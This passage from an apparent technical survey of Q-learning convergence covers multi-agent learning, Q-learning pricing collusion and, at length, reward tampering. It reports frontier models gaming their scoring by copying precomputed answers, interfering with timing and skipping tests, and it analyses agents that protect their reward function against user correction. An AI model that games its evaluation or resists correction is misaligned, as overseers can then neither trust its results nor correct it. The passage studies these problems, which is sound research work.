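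The method reaches equilibrium with probability 1 in weakly acyclic games. In these games, from any starting policies, some sequence of strict improvements by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium in deterministic policies. The route from 5 to 6 to 7 in Claus and Boutilier's game is such a sequence. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because it has no deterministic equilibrium. The agents must also start and end their phases together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* removes this requirement by using constant step sizes, which let a learner quickly forget its experience with opponents' old policies. However, it guarantees equilibrium only with high probability.

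*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021), by Sayin and colleagues, gives a method for agents in zero-sum Markov games that don't see their opponent's actions or know that the game is zero-sum. Each agent updates its Q-values quickly and its estimates of the states' values slowly. The value estimates barely change while the Q-values adjust, so in each state the agents play nearly the same one-step game over and over. The value estimates converge to the equilibrium values if both agents use the method, and an agent learns a best reply if its opponent settles on a fixed strategy.

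| Method | Games with a proof | What the proof demands |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Two-player zero-sum Markov games | Seeing the opponent's actions; every joint action infinitely often |
| Nash-Q | Markov games whose one-step games all meet Hu and Wellman's conditions | Seeing all actions and rewards; one table per player |
| Leslie and Collins | One-state games with two players, zero-sum or with identical rewards | Permanent softmax exploration |
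| Arslan and Yüksel | Weakly acyclic Markov games | Long phases that start together |
| Sayin and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum Markov games | Both players using the same two-speed method |

### Self-play

In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself. The simplest exact form of self-play is naive policy iteration, which treats a zero-sum game like a single-agent problem. In each round, it computes the values of the current pair of policies, then gives both players their equilibrium strategies for the one-step game that uses these values as the future payoffs.

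Van der Wal showed in 1978 that the method can cycle. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) gives an example with a single state, whose value is v. Each entry below is the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, a total that one player tries to minimize and the other to maximize.

| | High player plays 1 | High player plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low player plays 1 | −3 + 0.75v | −6 + 0.25v |
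| Low player plays 2 | −2 + 0.75v | −1 + 0.75v |

If both players start with action 1, the value is −3/(1 − 0.75) = −12. With v = −12, the rows of the matrix are (−12, −9) and (−11, −10), and the equilibrium is for both to play action 2, which has value −1/(1 − 0.75) = −4. With v = −4, the rows are (−6, −7) and (−5, −4), and the equilibrium is for both to play action 1 again. The computed value therefore alternates between −12 and −4 forever. The true value is −8, and at equilibrium the low player chooses action 1 and the high player chooses action 2.

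The policy improvement theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that one agent changes its policy while everything else stays the same. Both players change their policies at once, in opposite directions. Each makes a good choice for one step if both then return to their old policies, but neither does.

Shapley's 1953 value iteration for zero-sum games avoids this problem because its operator is the same contraction that minimax-Q uses. In the example, starting from −12, it gives −10, −8.5, −8.125 and −8.03. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) combines the two methods by looking several steps ahead before choosing the policies, and proves that the result converges exponentially fast in all discounted zero-sum Markov games. Two sweeps of value iteration before each choice are enough in the example. From either −12 or −4, the players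 then choose the right actions and the next value is −8. There were earlier fixes, including one by Bertsekas in 2021 that needs more storage.

### Q-learners that set prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing firms that used Q-learning to set prices. The game isn't zero-sum, since both firms can gain from high prices, and no convergence theorem covered the firms' learning algorithms.

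In the basic version, two firms with a unit cost of 1 set prices at the same time in every period. Firm i sells

q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ_j exp((2 − p_j)/0.25)).

If the two firms played only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices in a range slightly wider than 1.47 to 1.92, and its state was the pair of prices from the previous period. Its table therefore had 3,375 entries, 15 for each of the 225 states. The discount factor was 0.95.

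The algorithms were ε-greedy, with ε = exp(−βt) in period t. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of β and a constant step size α. They treated a session as settled when neither algorithm's greedy policy had changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods.

This setup breaks several assumptions of the single-agent theorem, because the rival is learning, the step size doesn't shrink, and exploration ends. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, each firm makes only about 250,000 random choices in total, however long the session lasts. Nearly all sessions still settled, after 400,000 to several million periods, but only when exploration had almost stopped. Because demand was deterministic, each firm by then faced a problem with hardly any randomness, where a constant step size does no harm.

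Calvano and colleagues describe in detail the sessions with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. Both prices became constant in 64% of these sessions, alternated between two pairs in 24%, and followed longer cycles in the rest. On average, the firms earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over the one-shot equilibrium. Over the whole grid, this share ranged from 70% to 90%. When both algorithms settled on the same price, it was often 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the one-shot price to the monopoly price. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so this price yields most of the extra profit. The share was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

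To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival then lowered its own price, and both returned to the old prices within about five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They interpreted the rival's response as punishment, and so the high prices as genuine collusion. They also reported that in about half the sessions each firm's policy was a best reply to the other's in the states that occurred in play, but that policies were very rarely best replies in every state.

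### Were the firms colluding?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, froze their tables and tested them. The average price was again about two thirds of the way to the monopoly price (an index of 0.67).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One firm cuts its price for one period | The rival's price falls in 1,013 pairs; the old prices or cycle return in 1,006 |
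| One firm raises its price to the monopoly level | The rival's price falls in 960 pairs, then prices return |
| Random tables replace the trained ones | Prices return in 70% of trials, against 99% for trained tables |
| The opponent cooperates until someone undercuts it, then charges the one-shot price forever | 77% of algorithms undercut it within four periods |
| Algorithms from different pairs meet | The price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
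| An exact calculation finds the best reply to the frozen rival | It earns 17.5% more than the learned policy on average |

A price drop after a rival's increase is odd for a punishment, although repeated-game theory allows strategies that react to any departure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's explanation is that, in 914 of the pairs, all 225 states eventually lead to the same prices, so prices would return to that level after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same in 92% of their sessions, but they argued that a system merely returning to the same prices would not lower them further after a small cut, as theirs did.

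The more serious objection is that the best-reply calculation found both firms playing best replies in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The two papers seem to differ because Calvano and colleagues, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read their method, checked single-action changes followed by a return to the learned policy. If no such change helps in any state, the policy improvement theorem implies that the policy is optimal. But their equilibrium check covered only the states that occurred in play, and a longer deviation can reach other states, where the learned policy is poor. Training also differed. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the gain from the best reply was 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to say how typical that is.

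On this evidence, prices stay high because the algorithms have stopped trying profitable deviations. Earlier work is consistent with this explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a finding by Asker and colleagues that prices fall to the competitive level if short-sighted algorithms also learn what they would have earned at other prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that reach high prices after limited exploration, even though they remember too little to threaten competitors.

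It is unclear whether this could happen in real markets. At one price change per hour, a million periods last 114 years. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first, but when they paired algorithms from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Once the algorithms could learn again, they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms learn collusive prices much faster, with each firm's policy a best reply to the other's, though only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

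*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves part of what the simulations showed. It analyses standard Q-learning with limited experimentation, for any number of firms and any finite set of prices. It gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. Once experimentation ends, the firms keep charging the same prices forever, because they never discover that undercutting would raise their profits.

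## What do the proofs say when an agent can alter its own reward signal?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning is about the number the learner receives as its reward, whatever produces that number. If an agent can alter its reward signal and the theorem's assumptions still hold, the Q-table converges to the optimal values for the altered signal. The assumptions may fail if the state does not record the change, or if the agent can change the learner itself.

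The rewards a designer intended, the readings of a stuck sensor and the output of a hacked scoring program can all meet the theorem's conditions on rewards. An error that fades to zero on average doesn't change the values the algorithm converges to, but a permanent error becomes part of the rewards that define Q*.

### When the state records the tampering

Suppose we add a third action at Home, pressing a button. Pressing gives a reward of 0 and leads to a new state, Pressed, where the only action is to wait. Waiting gives a reward of 10 per step, and the agent never leaves. The designer considers time spent in Pressed worthless.

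Waiting forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.

| State | Action | Q* without the button | Q* with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 17.2 | 82 |
| Home | go | 18 | 72.9 |
| Home | press | | 90 |
| Away | stay | 20 | 74.9 |
| Away | return | 16.2 | 81 |
| Pressed | wait | | 100 |

Tampering is now optimal from both of the original states, since an agent that is Away should return Home and press. Pressing is the best action at Home for any discount factor above 0.1, so a more short-sighted agent would do the same. This policy earns nothing by the designer's measure once the agent has pressed.

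The enlarged problem is a finite MDP with bounded, stationary rewards, so the theorem applies. Q-learning converges to the last column if the learner keeps updating every state-action pair. It can't do this in a single run, because the process is not irreducible. As in the variant of Home and Away without the return action, an agent whose Q-table starts at zero collects 10 per step forever after pressing, but its entry for pressing stays at 0.

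An agent with GLIE exploration would still press eventually, with probability 1, because it explores every action, whatever value its table gives to pressing. It would eventually jump in the earlier example for the same reason.

If the designer keeps resetting the agent to Home, pressing soon has a higher value in the table than going. With a step size of ½ and starting from a table of zeros, five steps of waiting raise the entry for waiting to 22.6. The target for the next press is then 0.9 × 22.6 = 20.4, which is already above 18, the value of going when there is no button.

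### When the state does not record it

Now suppose that pressing leaves the agent at Home and sets a permanent flag. The first press earns a reward of 0, and every later reward is 10, whatever the agent does. The state is still either Home or Away, so it doesn't include whether the flag is set.

After the press, the rewards never change. The result for rewards that settle therefore applies, and if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, all five entries converge to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The agent then has no reason to prefer any action. Its preferences can disappear long before the table converges. For example, if the table was accurate at the time of the press, and each sweep updates every entry with a step size of 1, all five entries equal 35.2 after two sweeps and stay equal as they rise toward 100.

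Every policy is optimal for these rewards, so convergence doesn't determine what the agent does. An agent that stops exploring after the press would keep its old behavior. It would go Away and stay there, because the entry for staying rises first. It would receive 10 per step and earn 2 by the designer's measure.

The result is different if the designer occasionally starts a new episode with the agent at Home and the flag off. The flag then acts as hidden state, and under a fixed exploration policy Q-learning converges to values based on average rewards. Let f be the share of visits to Home on which the flag is already on. The average reward at Home is 1 + 9f for staying and 10f for pressing. Both actions leave the agent at Home, so the learned value of pressing is lower by 1 − f, and the learned greedy policy never presses.

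Yet an agent that pressed at the start of every long episode would collect about 90 in reward. Q-learning doesn't learn to press because its target contains only the next reward and the table's value for Home, which is the same whether the flag is on or off. A method that learns from complete returns, such as Monte Carlo control or a policy gradient, would credit pressing with the later rewards and so learn to press.

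### When the agent can change the learner

An action might edit the Q-table, the step size or the exploration rule instead of the reward signal. The Q-learning convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only Q-learning updates change the table and that the step sizes and state-action visits meet its conditions.

- **The table.** Suppose pressing pays 0, leaves the agent at Home and sets its own entry to 1,000. A single edit does no lasting harm, since the theorem allows any starting table. With a step size of ½, 79 further presses would bring the entry below 18. If every press makes the edit again, though, a greedy agent presses forever for no reward.
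- **The step size.** If pressing sets all later step sizes to zero, their sum is finite and the table freezes with whatever errors it has.
- **The exploration rule.** After the five updates in the first section's example, the table ranked staying Home at 0.5 and going at 0.45. If the agent stopped exploring at that point, it would stay Home forever.

Adding the learner's memory to the state can't fix this if the learner stores its values in a table. Even if each entry could hold only two values, a table with N entries would have 2ᴺ possible contents. If the state included those contents, the table would need at least 2ᴺ entries, which is more than N.

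*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) formally models agents that can alter their own reward signal. At each step, the agent's next policy depends on its current policy, the state and the action, so an action can damage or rewrite the policy. When predicting the future, a self-corruption aware agent takes into account that its policy may change, while a self-corruption unaware agent assumes that it will follow its chosen policy forever. The model describes what these agents would prefer, but it isn't a proof that a learner converges.

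If outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy, the optimal policy may also fail to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which Q-learning is designed to solve. Bell and colleagues note that this happens in their version of Newcomb's Problem.

### Corrupted reward channels

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered idealised agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations, including its reward. They argued that an agent that maximises reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from false observations.

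Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) generalised the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. A corrupt reward MDP has a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. The corruption may come from a bug, a misjudgement or deliberate tampering. They measure regret in true reward, against the best policy for the actual problem, and point out that tabular Q-learning converges to a policy that maximises the observed reward.

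One impossibility result applies when every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible. In that case, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest worst-case regret that any agent could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world that has the same observed rewards but different true ones. If we divide the rewards in Home and Away by ten and include the Pressed state, the agent observes 0.1 for staying Home, 0.2 for staying Away, 1 for waiting in Pressed and 0 for the other actions. These are the true rewards in one world, while in the mirror world each true reward is 1 minus the observed one. Waiting in Pressed then earns 0, and the best policy is to move between Home and Away forever, earning 1 for each move.

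The agent observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. The best possible totals are t − 1 and t, so in at least one world the agent's total is at least (t − 1)/2 below the best possible.

A designer therefore has to assume something about how the observed and true rewards are related. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. To make the problem easier, they also assume that the agent can reach every state, can stay in any state, and has many high-reward states to choose from. Even so, with 100 risky states, of which two or more may be corrupt, the worst-case loss for an agent that maximises observed reward approaches 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1.

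Almost the same is true of an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best. For nearly all prior beliefs, another world would produce the same observations, but in that world this state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward.

A small grid world illustrates the result. Goal tiles have a reward of 0.9, empty tiles 0.1, and one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The table shows average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

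| Agent | Observed reward, four goal tiles | True reward, four goal tiles | True reward, one goal tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.378 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.049 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, as the theorem predicts. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays in it. With four goal tiles, it usually picks one of them, but with only one goal tile, random choice helps much less. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent's worst-case loss is about 0.06 per step.

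Another remedy is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it can't check a high reward from a corrupt state against any other observation. Suppose the agent can observe the reward of Pressed from both Home and Away, and that observations from at most one state are false. If the two observations agree, they must be true, and the agent learns that Pressed is worthless without ever pressing. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states.

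These results assume that the corruption in each state is fixed, so they apply to the version with the Pressed state but not the version with the hidden flag. The 2017 paper left open the case where an agent can influence the corruption.

### Which changes an agent has reason to make

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to work out when tampering serves an agent's objective. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects among the agent's actions, the states, the reward function and the rewards. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases the reward it optimises. If no path leads from the agent's action through the reward function to such a reward, the agent has no reason to change the function to increase that reward. If a path exists, the diagram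 can't establish whether the agent has a reason to tamper, because it doesn't show how strong the effects are.

Tampering with the reward function, such as editing its code, differs from tampering with its input, such as putting a picture in front of a camera. The delusion box is an example of input tampering. An agent that relies on the same camera as the reward function has less reason to cover it, since the agent may need the information.

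They also argue that an ordinary MDP does not contain enough information to identify reward-function tampering. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions it is supposed to work. In the Pressed example, the Q-table would be the same if the button instead opened a factory that the designer wanted.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

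Everitt and colleagues credit Schmidhuber (2007) with current-reward-function optimisation, a way to remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function. At each moment, the agent predicts future states and scores them with the reward function it has now, even if that function would have changed by then.

In the hidden-flag example, the current reward function still gives 1 for staying Home and 2 for staying Away after the press. Pressing wastes a step and is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, compared with 18 for going, so the agent doesn't press. If the function already gives 10 to the Pressed state, the method gives no protection, because it stops the agent from changing the function but doesn't correct mistakes in it.

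There are two versions, which differ in whether the agent expects its own future behaviour to change if its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues compare them in a grid world where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The current reward function wrongly rewards rocks, but a user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds by stepping on certain tiles.

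| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
| Uses its current function and expects its future behaviour to change | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores such changes | Neither avoids the user nor changes the rewards, and collects diamonds |

An agent that expects its behaviour to change protects its reward function against both accidents and correction, while an agent that ignores the change accepts correction but doesn't guard against accidents. Based on the work on interruptions, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore the change, and that some versions of SARSA may expect it. Ordinary Q-learning still learns from the rewards it receives, so it presses the button that leads to Pressed.

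The argument requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, and the agent that expects its behaviour to change must learn nothing about the world from later reward functions.

An agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. It would then gain nothing by altering the function, though it might have a reason to make the evidence more informative, possibly by interrogating the user by force. To address input tampering, designers could make the reward depend on the agent's overall beliefs about the world instead of the latest camera image. These claims all concern agents that plan optimally. The paper doesn't prove that a learning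 algorithm converges to such behaviour, and proposes developing practical algorithms as the next step.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a convergence result for a learner. A supervisor rates how good an action is in the current state, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can use γ = 0 and prefer the action with the highest rating. The agent takes one action but asks the supervisor about another, which it samples independently from nearly the same policy, and it learns only from the rating of the second action.

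Suppose the supervisor's ratings at Home are 18 for going, 17.2 for staying and 0 for pressing, and pressing adds 100 to whatever rating the agent receives in that step. If the agent asks about the action it takes, pressing appears to be worth 100. If it chooses the action it asks about and the action it takes independently and at random, it presses a third of the time, whatever it asks about. The average ratings are then 51.3 for going, 50.5 for staying and 33.3 for pressing. Tampering raises all three by the same amount, so their order is still correct.

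The Q-learning version also divides each step size by the probability of asking about that action, so that every entry moves toward its ratings at the same average speed. Without this correction, an agent that often presses also asks mostly about pressing, so most of the inflated ratings go to that entry. Uesato and colleagues found that the algorithm can then converge to tampering.

With the correction, the difference between any two entries in a state provably converges with probability 1 to the difference between the supervisor's corresponding ratings. The ratings may be inflated, so the entries need not converge to the supervisor's ratings. In the example, the entry for going ends up 0.8 above the one for staying and 18 above the one for pressing. The proof adapts the one by Jaakkola and colleagues.

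The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Suppose instead that tampering reverses the sign of the rating, and that the agent tampers with probability p. The average rating is then 1 − 2p times the true one, so if the agent tampers more than half the time, tampering looks best and the agent keeps doing it. The method also relies on a supervisor who can judge long-term consequences accurately.

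Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural networks in a simulated 3D environment from *REALab* (2020). Agents collected apples, and the distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
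|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from ratings of its own actions | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from ratings of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

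Much of the improvement came from using γ = 0. Agents with γ = 0 tampered when they happened to come across a block, but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and the policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent trained on secure rewards. The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

The results are averages over two training runs. The ratings came from the network of the agent trained on secure rewards, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks. *REALab* also notes that its blocks are less closely tied to the tasks than human interaction is in the real world, which makes tampering less likely.

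### Models that interfere with their scoring

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described recent examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One model, asked to make a program faster, wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already computed, and also interfered with the timing. OpenAI researchers reported another case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). During training, a model learned to get credit for programming tasks by ending the run early or skipping the tests, without writing a correct solution.

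Neither case confirms or refutes a tabular theorem. The theorems don't apply to these models, which use neural networks and don't visit every state and action again and again in training. Such a model might tamper with its reward without having converged, or never tamper because it never tried to during training. OpenAI's example is what one would expect if training makes rewarded actions more likely, as long as the model occasionally tries the exploit. In METR's tests, the score wasn't used to train the model, so there was no convergence to observe.

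The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the convergence theorems do not apply to real agents because these agents won't explore taking over their reward signal. OpenAI's case shows that training can discover at least simple exploits, such as skipping a test. Taking control of the whole reward process is much harder to discover by accident, so the case doesn't settle whether an agent would explore it.

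A finite problem that a table can represent is a much better test of the theorem. The grid world with the corrupt tile is such a problem, and Q-learning settled on that tile.

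## What does convergence say about an agent's behaviour and aims?

If a Q-table has converged and the agent acts greedily on it, the agent takes an optimal action in every state the table lists. We can infer little about the agent's aims from this, because many reward functions make the same actions optimal. Researchers also disagree about whether agents trained by reinforcement learning come to pursue reward itself, and about how the convergence theorems bear on that question.

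### What a converged table settles

Within its limits, the guarantee supports firm predictions of behaviour. In the version of Home and Away with the button, anyone who knows the rewards can predict, without a theory of what the agent wants, that a converged greedy agent at Home will press the button.

Convergence of the Q-values guarantees that a learner's greedy choice settles only if there is a single best action. With γ = 0.5, staying Home and going Away are both worth exactly 2, so an agent that never leaves Home and an agent that goes at once are both optimal. A learner's greedy choice can switch between the two forever, because both Q-values converge to 2 and tiny errors determine which is higher.

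The table has no row for a state the designer left out. If a road opens from Away to a third place, the agent's choice in that place depends on whatever default the programmer wrote.

The entries also describe the problem as it was during training. Suppose the reward for staying Away becomes 0 after the table has converged. If learning has stopped, the agent stays there forever and gets no reward. If learning continues with a step size of ½, the agent stays five more times, and the entry for staying falls from 20 to 15.5. The agent then returns because the entry for returning is higher, at 16.2.

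The guarantee covers only greedy choices, and only once the value table is accurate enough. An agent that chooses actions at random despite having a perfect table, or that jumps into a trap while exploring, doesn't contradict the theorem.

### One policy, many reward functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to the rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

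F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Away has a potential of 5 and Home has 0, going gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, returning loses 5, and staying Away loses 0.5.

| State | Action | Original reward | Original Q* | Shaped reward | Shaped Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 1 | 17.2 | 1 | 17.2 |
| Home | go | 0 | 18 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Away | stay | 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Away | return | 0 | 16.2 | −5 | 11.2 |

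Going now gives a larger immediate reward than staying Home, but the best policy is the same. Along any path, the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses the same discounted amount on departure, so all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state. Every return from Away therefore falls by 5 and every return from Home stays the same, so the ranking of the actions in each state doesn't change.

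A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 for every arrival at Away and no penalty for leaving. Going to Away and staying there is worth 5 + 18 = 23, but moving back and forth forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. The agent therefore moves back and forth, which gets no reward under the original rewards. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses of this kind. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the MDP, the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy are adding potential-based bonuses and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

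If the transitions are known, many more reward functions fit the same policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them. In a deterministic problem, one can construct them by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state s. An action that should be optimal gets the reward Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′), where s′ is the next state, and every other action gets less than its own value of Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′).

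For example, let Ψ be 0 in both Home and Away. The reward for going Away or staying there is then 0, while the reward for staying Home might be −1 and the reward for returning −1,000. An agent that is optimal for these rewards behaves exactly like one that is optimal for the original rewards, so an observer who sees only behaviour can't tell whether an agent is collecting a reward of 2 per step or avoiding penalties.

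Seeing an agent's mistakes narrows down the reward functions it could have. An observer who knows β and sees how often a Boltzmann agent chooses each action can work out the gaps between the Q-values, which are 0.8 at Home and 3.8 at Away. These gaps are the same under the original and the shaped rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for an agent that applies the Boltzmann rule to Q*, the policy determines the reward function up to shaping and a further change they call S′-redistribution.

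S′-redistribution is any change to the rewards for particular next states that keeps the average reward of each state-action pair the same. If the transitions and γ are fixed, only these changes to the rewards leave Q* the same, because the average rewards can be recovered by subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from each entry in the Q* table. For staying Home, this gives 17.2 − 0.9 × 18 = 1.

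Because each action in Home and Away has only one possible next state, the table leaves open only the rewards for moves that never happen. Suppose the reward function gave a reward of 3 when the agent tried to go and ended up at Home. This never happens in the original problem, so Q* stays the same. If someone later closed the road, always trying to go would be worth 30 under this reward function, and always staying Home would be worth 10.

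The same ambiguity arises in agents trained with neural networks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention an agent that got a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about AI systems that developers train and then deploy. Three kinds of system can all be optimal in training and behave in the same way there:

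- a system that aims for reward or for being selected;
- a system that wants long-term power and performs well in order to be deployed;
- a system with a patchwork of narrow aims, such as pleasing the user, that happen to score well.

### Does a Q-table value reward?

A Q-table entry is a prediction of discounted reward. The agent pursues reward only because it picks the action with the highest entry in each state. A program that picked the lowest entry would use the same table to stay Home forever and earn 10 instead of 18.

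Even the distinction between a reward and a prediction can be arbitrary. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards in addition to the original rewards, while the other receives only the original rewards but starts with each state's potential added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, the two make the same updates throughout learning.

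For example, suppose one learner in Home and Away starts from zeros with the shaped rewards, and the other starts with 5 in both Away entries and the original rewards. When the first learner goes Away, its target is 4.5 + 0 = 4.5. The second learner's target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. From then on, their entries for Away always differ by 5 and their entries for Home are equal, so they behave the same way if they choose actions using only the differences between action values. Watching their behaviour therefore can't show whether the 5 came from the reward or from the initial guess.

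One can instead define reward-seeking by behaviour, whether or not the agent represents reward internally. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. By this definition, a converged greedy agent in the problem with the button is a reward optimizer, since it gives up the task for the higher reward. The theorem does not extend this to choices outside the table, so a converged table for the original Home and Away contains no information about whether its agent would press a button.

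### Turner's argument

Turner argued in his 2022 essay that reward will probably not be the main thing that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning pursue. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the robot's computations about trash get stronger. The robot may later understand what the button does, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to try to get it pressed.

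Turner uses the example of a drug to explain why he sets the convergence theorems aside. Suppose that taking a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Value iteration passes this high value back from state to state until the best policy is to travel there and take it. Real learning algorithms don't force anyone to do this, because a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. A real agent won't explore taking over its reward signal either, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit".

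The example leaves out two details. One is the discount factor. Suppose a road from Home takes k steps with no reward and then gives a reward of 1,000 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, taking it is worth 10,000 × 0.9ᵏ. A 59-step road is worth about 20, more than the 18 from going Away, but a 60-step road is worth slightly less than 18. Even a converged agent takes the road only if its discount factor is high enough for the road's length.

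Value iteration doesn't explore, so an agent with an accurate model could work out that the trip is worthwhile without ever having tried the drug. Only the Q-learning theorem requires trying every action in every state. Turner's objection is therefore strong against agents that learn only from their own experience and much weaker against agents that plan with a model.

Turner is right that no convergence proof covers a Q-learner that must survive in the real world. But this doesn't show that the learner won't pursue reward, because a theorem's conclusion may still be true for other reasons when its conditions fail.

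In the problem with the button, for example, suppose a purely greedy learner starts with every entry at 100 and uses a step size of ½. It breaks ties at Home in the order stay, go, press, and at Away in the order stay, return. Each action it tries before waiting in Pressed ends up with an entry below 100, so it stays Home, goes, stays Away and returns. Pressing is then the only action at Home whose entry is still 100, so the learner presses on its fifth step and collects 10 per step forever. It ends up where the optimal policy would take it, even though it tries five of the six actions only once each and the theorem requires infinitely many visits to each.

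The drug example therefore removes one reason to expect reward optimizers, but it isn't evidence that they won't arise. The rest of Turner's essay does argue against expecting them. First, selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a red goal, training selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. Second, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things. As Turner says, this second point shows only that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it.

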